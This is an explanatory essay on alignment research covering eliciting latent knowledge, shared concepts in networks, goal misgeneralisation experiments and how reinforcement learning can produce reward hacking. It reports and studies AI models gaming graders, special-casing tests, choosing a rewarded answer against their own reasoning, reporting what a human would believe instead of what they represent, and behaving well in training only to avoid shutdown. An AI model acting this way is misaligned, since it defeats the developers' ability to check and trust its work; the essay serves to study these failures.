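Suppose designers train a model to answer questions truthfully, and people supply the right answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu use a thought experiment to ask what the model would learn. An AI guards a diamond in a vault with the help of a predictor, a network that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would then look fine, but the predictor may represent the theft internally, since it needs to keep track of what happens in the vault.

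The designers add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. The reporter could become a direct translator, which answers with what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If people were right in every training case, the two give identical answers on those cases. But if someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide it, only the direct translator reports the theft.

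The designers want the direct translator, and its instruction is simple to state ("say what you know"), but to follow it the reporter has to find the relevant facts inside another network. A very capable predictor might not represent the world in terms of diamonds and vaults, and the more its concepts differ from human ones, the more complicated the translation becomes. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason from what they see. That model is no harder to learn when the predictor is more capable, and a predictor trained on data about people may already contain most of it. Any mistakes in the training answers also give the human simulator an advantage, because it can reproduce them, just as the policy that predicted its grader scored higher than the intended one.

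Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the direct translator. One is to penalise computation, since working through a person's reasoning takes computation and the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is. They object that the translation could also need a lot of computation if the predictor's concepts are strange enough. They were looking for a training scheme with no conceivable counterexample, so they rejected every scheme that had one. Their report therefore gives good reason not to take direct translation for granted, but it does not estimate how often training would produce a human simulator.

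Experiments on existing language models are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. The researchers then used the Alice prompts to train a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. On the Bob prompts, where the model's own answers were wrong, the best probe still separated true from false statements, closing 89% of the gap between the misleading and the truthful answers. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%. So the models had kept a representation of the truth that a very simple reporter could find. The mistakes were artificial, though, and the researchers had correct answers to train the probe on, whereas people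 training a reporter for the vault would be unable to label the cases that fooled them.

### Do networks and people share concepts?

The difficulty of learning the direct translator depends largely on whether the predictor's concepts resemble ours. According to researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, they often will. In this view, very different learners will arrive at the same summaries, such as "tree" or "temperature", because the world is structured so that those summaries carry the information that is useful elsewhere.

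Levine describes how Wentworth and David Lorell have put part of the hypothesis in mathematical form. Their work on natural latents gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other. For example, suppose two people each watch a thousand flips of the same bent coin. Once the coin's bias is known, one batch of flips gives no further information about the other, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias closely.

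Suppose another learner uses a variable V that can also be worked out from either batch alone. When the bias is fixed, the two batches are independent, yet both give the same value of V. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so V cannot vary while the bias is fixed. This means V can be calculated from the bias. If V also makes the batches independent, the same argument shows that the bias can be calculated from V. Wentworth and Lorell's result also covers cases where the conditions hold only approximately, as they do with a finite number of flips.

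The theorem is reassuring for things that leave many separate traces, as a diamond in a vault normally does. It helps less with a concept like "what the designers would want in a case nobody has considered", because few separate pieces of evidence reveal it. The theorem also applies only if the two models make the same predictions, but designers most need a translation when the model predicts better than they can.

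There is also evidence that networks with different training become more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models with vision models on about a thousand pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. The highest agreement score was about 0.16, which means the lists shared an average of 1.6 of their ten items, compared with about 0.1 items expected by chance. This is clear evidence that the models share some structure, although most of it is not shared.

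Different kinds of training can also converge on something designers do not want. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* finds that different kinds of narrow harmful training change a model's weights in strongly similar directions. Li and colleagues found that such convergence does not extend to every pair of datasets. In one model, the internal directions linked to misalignment had a similarity of 0.77 between training on medical advice and training on financial advice, where 1 would mean identical, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code.

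### Readable neurons

If networks used concepts entirely unlike ours, their parts should be hard to describe in words, and for years they seemed to be. Researchers often found that a single neuron, one of the units in a network's layers, responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including him, had misread much of this evidence. From preliminary checks of a 32-billion-parameter language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In his view, neurons that seem to mix concepts have usually added them in small steps. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself",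 which doesn't contain that sequence of letters.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested short descriptions of neurons written by AI agents. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

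These findings make a network of wholly alien concepts much less plausible, at least for language models trained on human text, but they do not make whole computations easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody outside Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, has yet checked the 90% estimate directly, and the estimate depends on what counts as one job.

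### Having a concept and acting on it

Shared concepts would make the intended solution easier to learn. As a rough calculation, suppose a model already has a million concepts. Picking one out takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, whereas building a new concept from nothing might take thousands. If one of the million is "what is true", a reporter needs only those 20 bits to point to it, which removes most of the direct translator's disadvantage in the vault example. But a model trained on human writing very probably also has the concept "what this person would believe", which also takes about 20 bits to point to.

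A ready-made human concept for the intended solution could lead gradient descent to learn it instead of a pattern that people have no concept for, such as the faint textures in photographs. If the alternative is also a human concept, such as what a reviewer will approve of, the two are about equally easy to learn, and which one is learned depends on the training data or the reward.

A model can also have a concept without acting on it. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model that Nadaf studied gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. When Nadaf strengthened the model's internal pattern for a reckless speaker, without changing any weights, the share of misaligned answers rose as high as 45.4%. The model could already represent such a speaker, but its earlier training had kept it from answering like one. Restoring good answers can be just as easy. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment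 caused by training on insecure code with about 200 examples of good answers, far too few to teach a model from scratch what a good answer is.

Training seems to change how a model uses its concepts more readily than which concepts it has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They also tested methods that developers had used to make models forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model may also be able to put into words only part of what it represents. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that language models have a limited set of internal representations available for report, and that a much larger amount of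 their processing is unavailable. A predictor could therefore represent the theft of the diamond in terms that people would understand, while the reporter attached to it kept describing the picture in front of the camera.

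## Learned goals that match the intended goal only in training

A model can learn an unintended goal even when the reward is correct in every training episode. If the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end of the level in training, a model that learns to go right earns the same reward as one that learns to go to the coin. Their behaviour differs only in levels where the coin is somewhere else. If a model still plays competently in those levels but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.

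Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined goal misgeneralization as a case where a policy earns little reward after a distribution shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimise something other than the reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any kind of learning. They also required that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little prompting or fine-tuning would get it to do the task. A goal here is a task that the model's behaviour accomplishes well, and neither definition assumes that the model has anything like a desire.

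### Incompetence, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

An incompetent model also earns little reward after a shift, but its behaviour doesn't accomplish anything else either. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for the difference, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised a single route, and got lost from a new starting point, had a probability of 7%. The calculation has to cover every possible goal, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

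Reward hacking keeps earning a high reward, while a misgeneralised goal earns a low one as soon as the cases differ from those in training, so anyone still computing the reward would see the misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction and uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the model receives an imperfect proxy for the intended goal.

With language models, it can be hard to tell whether a bad answer comes from goal misgeneralisation or from a faulty reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned "give an informative answer" from harmless questions, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in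 which case the reward was at fault.

### The coin and the misleading partner

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels full of obstacles and enemies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin at random, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

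The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The study suggests that this small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward with an invisible coin as with a visible one.

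A goal of reaching the end wall would also explain the agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. Their training method also uses a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values next to the wall, and adding or removing a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The same rewards had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin within one system, with the agent's actions favouring movement to the right and the critic favouring positions near the wall.

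A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Misgeneralisation fell sharply when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The linear model with 1% conflicting examples also reached the intended solution, though slowly, and the coin agents trained for a long time. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large region in training.

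The proxy does not have to match the reward perfectly. In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

Shah and colleagues found a more harmful failure in a three-dimensional game where the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training, a partner often showed the right order, but the agent earned reward only for its own correct visits. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got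 stuck near the top of the map. That failure was harmless by comparison, because doing nothing usually scores about zero.

Unlike most examples, this game was not designed to produce goal misgeneralisation. But its training included a separate loss for predicting the partner's position, which may have made following the partner easier to learn.

An agent's own actions can also cause the distribution shift. In a simpler game from the same paper, the agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, learned to favour shields. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then continued to favour shields over apples. Training on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

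### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent appears to have learned to pursue a colour rather than a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found a less natural explanation than a preference for colour or shape. Digital images have separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red or only the green channel. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. Those that went for the line might look as if they preferred its shape when they were using the green channel,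 and those that went for the gem might look as if they preferred yellow when they were using the red channel.

These agents' training differed only in the random seed, which also determined the training mazes. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the backgrounds black, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so someone who had trained only a few agents would probably have missed this preference.

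### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents moved through random mazes of 8 by 8 cells, earning 1 point for reaching a particular object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. There were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained separate copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

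Each test maze contained two objects. With an extra colour and two extra shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. The agents had trained with only one object in the maze, so they had no reason to choose consistently between two, and their choices could easily have been erratic.

To check, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players. For each agent, every object gets a score V, and the probability of choosing A over B is

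1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A scores 400 points more than object B, the agent chooses A ten times out of eleven. One score per object can describe an agent only if its choices are roughly consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Their predictions of which object the agent chose more often were correct in 89.73% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This average leaves out near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

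Shape generally affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, but the particular features also mattered. The agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Black had the least effect, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross strongly preferred red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on a red cross. This effect resembles gradient starvation.

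### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's ten numbers form a list w, and the value it gives the object is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far training on one feature affects others.
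2. Turn the values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. Simulate the first stage of training with 100 steps of gradient ascent on p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) is a measure of randomness that is highest at p = 0.5 and stops p from rising all the way to 1. For a second stage, continue from the resulting w with the new goal.
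4. Adjust S, τ and the common starting value of the ten numbers until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. These settings comprise 57 numbers, which are the same for all agents.

Without a second object in the maze, the simulated training has a simple solution. The gradient is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

so w moves only in the direction Sᵀφ and stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Each stage therefore makes the smallest change to w that gives the current goal its target value. As in linear regression, training leaves the perpendicular part of the starting numbers untouched.

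Suppose that all features are equally strong and don't affect one another, the agent's numbers start at zero, and the target value is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, its value is already 0.5 because it is red. Training then divides the missing 0.5 equally between red and cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
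| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent would prefer a black diamond to a black cross, although its most recent rewards came from a cross. In the real agents, features differ in strength. With Brown and Young's fitted matrix, an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond only 29%.

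Across the 298 agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases when reaching neither object counted as a possible outcome, and in 79.03% when the researchers removed that outcome. A version that used only the last stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%. Another version, which used both goals but not their order, scored 87.10% and 78.58%, almost as high as the full method. Including an agent's earlier goals therefore improves the predictions a lot, but including their order adds little on average.

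Those percentages include agents whose choices Brown and Young used to fit the method, but its average error was only about 1% higher on agents they held back. When they fitted it only to one-stage agents, the method still predicted two-stage agents with about half the error of a uniform guess.

The biggest weakness is that each agent was trained with only one random seed. Averaging over many agents partly makes up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that a single agent might have behaved differently with another seed. Shape played the stronger role in one study and colour in the other, but the studies used different networks, objects and images, so they don't establish which feature networks will prefer in general.

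### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a similar failure in language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn full marks either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same questions with the options shuffled. They then tested the models on 135 new questions, also with shuffled options.

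Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, got about 67% of multiple-choice questions right after training with shuffled answer positions. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, close to chance. With the same change in training, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy.

Some models could still solve the problems. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that two juice boxes differed in price by $2, which was option D, and then answered A. An AI judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of that model's test answers. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but the model's wrong answers clearly weren't all due to a loss of arithmetic ability.

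A weak model could also earn more reward by choosing A than by trying to solve the problems. If it could solve two thirds of them, switching to A would raise its training reward by half. In the first stage of training, models also had to answer with a letter without any reasoning, which probably favored the shortcut. Stronger models had less to gain, which may be why the larger Qwen models didn't learn it, though Llama 3.1-8B was fairly good at solving the problems and still learned to choose A.

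Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled answer options. Qwen2.5-3B almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but other models only partly recovered. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from subjects such as biology and management.

The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between earning money by killing people (option A) and by honest work (option B). It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts after the biased training, and in 70% after the extra training. When the researchers swapped the options, it never chose killing. The model had learned to prefer the letter A rather than violence, but in the original order its answer was just as bad. This is a single prompt, so it shows that the preference can lead to a harmful answer, but not how often it would.

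### The probability of learning "move right"

Nobody can yet calculate how often training will produce the wrong goal, even in the one-dimensional coin game. Levine posed this calculation as an open problem in September 2026. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The coin is placed at random in a fraction ε of the training episodes and at the right-hand end in the rest. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right when the coin is on the left. The answer should depend on ε, the network's width and how the inputs encode the game.

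In a small example, the input encoding determines whether a linear policy goes to the coin outside training. The policy's inputs are the distance to the coin, positive if the coin is on the right, and a constant c. A positive output means "go right". If the coin is always at least one step to the right in training, and sometimes exactly one, the maximum-margin weights are proportional to (1, c). When the coin is three steps to the left, the output is then proportional to c² − 3, so the policy goes to the coin if c is 1 and away from it if c is 2, even though c carries no information about where the coin is. Adding one training case with the coin one step to the left makes the weights converge, perhaps slowly, to the direction (1, 0), which makes the policy go to the coin for any value of c.

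According to Levine, the standard theories of infinitely wide networks agree with the linear result when their convergence assumptions hold, but the finite-width problem is open for every ε, including zero.

With a solution, a designer would know how many randomised episodes to include and whether a wider network would need fewer. They would also know whether a particular set-up fails in every run or only in, say, one run in fifty. A developer can find this out for a small maze agent by retraining it hundreds of times, but can't retrain a large language model that often.

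### From mazes to large pretrained models

The maze result most likely to apply to large models is that earlier training affects what a model learns from later rewards. In Countdown-Code, a few examples of cheating before reinforcement learning were enough to change what some language models learned. The finding about shape and colour is much less likely to apply, because Brown and Young attribute it to the type of image network they used. Their method also assumes that a goal's value is the sum of the values of its features. This assumption suits a goal such as a red cross, but may not suit one such as giving honest advice.

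Another advantage of language models over maze agents is that designers can tell them the intended goal in words, but this doesn't always work. Shah and colleagues told Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to ask for the values of unknown variables and to give the answer once it had them all. They included ten examples, each with two unknowns. When they then asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" This is poor evidence about models today, because Gopher was much weaker and was following examples in a prompt rather than learning from rewards.

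None of these experiments measures how common goal misgeneralisation is in practice. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to cause it, and the questions whose answer was always A were also designed to produce it. Anyone who suspects such a pattern can break it by shuffling the options, just as randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels removed most of the problem. Language models also train on far more varied material than a maze agent does, which should rule out many accidental proxies.

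The harder cases involve features that nobody thinks to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants rather than arrange meetings where its user prefers. They also consider a model that behaves well in training only to avoid being shut down. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores every episode, and that feature stays the same however varied the tasks are. As long as the grader is right, adding more kinds of task cannot distinguish a model that does the task from one that does whatever the grader will reward.

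## What reward does to the model being trained

In reinforcement learning, the grader's score affects the model only by changing its parameters. The model usually does not receive the score as an input. A model can therefore get a lot of reward without representing reward, and whether it learns to aim at reward depends on how the score changes its parameters and on what the model already does.

### The policy gradient

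Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some version of the policy gradient. The model attempts a task several times and the grader scores each attempt. Subtracting the average score gives each attempt's advantage. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable. The change to the parameters is

step size × average of [(R − b) × ∇ log p(attempt)]

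where R is the attempt's reward, b is the average reward, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that attempt more probable.

Suppose the model can only do an intended act A or a hack B. It stores one number for each, θ_A and θ_B, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula, p(B) = e^(θ_B) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)). The log-odds of B over A are then simply θ_B − θ_A. The average reward is p(A)r_A + p(B)r_B. Raising θ_B slightly raises p(B) at the rate p(A)p(B) and lowers p(A) equally fast, so the average reward rises at the rate

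p(A) × p(B) × (r_B − r_A)

For θ_A the rate is the same with the opposite sign. Gradient ascent moves each number in proportion to its own rate, so the log-odds of B over A change at the rate

2 × p(A) × p(B) × (r_B − r_A)

The more rewarding act always gains, but how fast it gains depends on how often the model already does it. If honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the model fails some tasks, and the hack always earns 1, the starting probability of the hack makes an enormous difference:

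| Starting probability of the hack | Initial change in log-odds per step | Steps until half of attempts are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004 | 270 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00004 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000004 | 2,500,000 |

The step size of 1 is arbitrary, but the ratios hold for any small step size. At first, a hack that the model tries once in a million attempts grows about 10,000 times more slowly than one it tries once in a hundred.

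These figures are calculated with the exact average reward, but real training can use only the attempts sampled. If a batch contains only A, the advantages add up to zero and neither number changes. A hack that the model never samples therefore does not become more likely.

A neural network does not store a separate number for each act, so rewarding a hack on one task can make a similar hack more likely on another, even if the model has never tried it there. Still, the calculation helps explain why a few cheating examples made such a difference when Khalifa and colleagues trained models on Countdown-Code.

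### When two behaviours earn the same reward

The policy gradient also affects behaviours that the grader cannot tell apart. The research group Geodesic studied this in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, using a softmax policy with three options, two of which earn the same high reward.

Suppose a model solves a task by one method in 20% of attempts, solves it by a second method in 10%, and fails in the other 70%. Success by either method earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the two methods have the same advantage. But the first occurs twice as often, so its logit (the number the model converts into a probability) rises twice as fast, and the gap between the methods grows. By the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, it uses the first method about 14 times as often as the second, even though both earned the same reward throughout.

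Chance can have the same effect. When Geodesic started the two methods at equal probability and simulated training on small batches, some runs ended with one method and some with the other, depending on which happened to come up in the first few steps. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the variation.

The two methods could also be two reasons for the same action, such as wanting to help the user and wanting a high score. Geodesic simulated a model with an aligned and a misaligned pattern of reasoning, which led to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two patterns had identical training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside training.

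In another simulation, a hack earned a reward of 1 and honest work earned 0.8. If the hack started rare enough, the model learned honest work first, but with enough training it always switched to the hack. A good starting point can therefore determine which of two equally rewarded behaviours the model learns, but it only delays a hack that earns more. Geodesic presents these simulations as aids to intuition and does not claim that language models behave the same way.

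### Does the model come to aim at reward?

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward, and some writers on AI risk concluded that a capable agent would want reward for its own sake. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this does not follow. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods and runs roughly as follows:

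1. Reward changes the model by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Nothing in the update tells the model that reward is good.
2. Which habits an update strengthens depends on what the model was already computing. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin is probably representing the trash and the bin, so it gets better at finding trash.
3. Thoughts about reward get no special treatment. If the robot works in a blue room, its reward also goes together with blue walls, yet few people expect it to start pursuing blue walls.
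4. Training does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies high reward, such as a clean floor. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that.
5. By the time the robot understands that pressing its own reward button would change its goals, it already cares about trash. Pressing the button would lead to less trash collected, so it has a reason not to press it.

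Some theorems guarantee that an agent ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that they require the agent to keep trying every action, which no real agent does. By the same logic, anyone whose brain finds cocaine rewarding would be certain to become addicted, even if they had never tried it.

In the original version of the essay, Turner made the first point more strongly, writing that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew that wording a few months later because it is not true of policy gradients in general. An update makes whatever parameter change most easily raises the probability of the rewarded output, and that change may not strengthen the computation that produced the output.

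The main objection appears in a long comment under the essay. The commenter argues that gradient descent searches for policies that earn a lot of reward. Once a model understands its situation well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to earn more than "try to complete the task", because no practical grader rewards exactly the completed task. The higher reward is already a strong reason to expect training to find that policy. The commenter also asks why the essay's argument would not apply to GPT-3. If gradient descent could only strengthen thoughts a model already had, it is hard to see how a network that began as random numbers learned to use the meanings of words.

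Turner's reply rests mainly on exploration. In supervised learning, every example shows the right output, so training can move a model towards behaviour it has never produced, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's own choices determine what it learns from. Turner imagines an agent that earlier rewards have taught to like raspberries, and a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 times as much reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it likes, it can stay out of the maze, and then no update pushes it towards blueberries. Another commenter found this odd, since an agent that can predict the update can presumably also predict the larger reward and would go and get it. Turner answered that the example shows only that such avoidance is possible, and could not say when it would happen.

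If A in the rate formula is working on the task and B is working out what the grader will reward, a perfect grader makes r_B − r_A zero, and reward gives no reason to expect B. Turner's fourth point describes this case. The critic assumes an imperfect grader, which makes the difference positive, as it is for the policy that gains three percentage points by predicting a flawed grader. Turner's third and fifth points then amount to the claim that p(B) starts near zero and that a capable agent might keep it there. Turner and the critic can both be right about the mathematics, so the remaining dispute is about how often real models reason about their grader before and during training, and how much they gain by it.

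Language models have strengthened the critic's side of that dispute. In 2022 Turner expected an agent to start thinking about reward too late for it to become a main goal, because the agent would learn about other things first. But a pretrained model has read about reward, graders and reward hacking before its first reinforcement learning step, so p(B) need not be tiny. Turner has since dropped the argument about timing and now considers reward optimisation more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task and interferes with the reward signal to get it.

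Turner also distinguishes this prediction from common reward hacking, such as writing out the answers that a test expects. A model can find an unintended way to pass a test without caring about reward. The distinction is sound, but a model that fakes its tests has still not done what its designer intended.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to examine when training would favor reasoning about the grader over habits that each suit only one kind of task. Reasoning about the grader can help on every task, so practice on one carries over to the others, while the habits may have to be learned separately. As the number of different tasks grows, this reasoning can start from a lower probability and still become dominant. The result assumes that the reasoning gives the model being trained some advantage and transfers at least as well as the habits do. It also ignores the extra computation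 the reasoning requires.

Researchers have begun to replace such assumptions with measurements. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that an earlier finding of growing reward-seeking did not replicate on the open model Olmo 3.

### Honest solutions that taught hacking

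If a model's computation matters as well as its output, training could go wrong even with a grader that makes no mistakes. In August 2025, researchers mentored by Turner tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each prompt gave a programming problem and several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test's input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

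Researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it hacked in 28% of attempts. They then sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept only the honest solutions, and checked the results by hand. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 examples, with the instruction to pass the tests removed from the prompt.

On new problems from the same source, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking went down, so the honest solutions were not harmful in themselves. The most likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the solutions. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered working around the wrong tests but then wrote the correct program. Fine-tuning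 without the instruction probably taught the model to think about passing the tests unasked, and on new problems this sometimes led it to hack.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every case, removing the instruction produced more hacking than leaving it in. The effect is therefore unlikely to come entirely from hidden patterns in the text that only the model that wrote it can pick up, as happens in some experiments where one model trains on another's output.

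Some readers objected that a language model had done the first round of sorting, so some hacks might have slipped through. The researchers had found and removed two or three, and they had seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Other readers pointed out that developers already use this technique on purpose. They train a model on answers written under a helpful prompt, with the prompt removed, and the model learns to behave as if the prompt were still there. On this view, the only surprise is that the effect remained after the researchers removed every hack.

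The researchers reported that the honest examples without the instruction caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. This is their most striking comparison but also their weakest because, as one reader objected, the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could have learned to hack only when told to.

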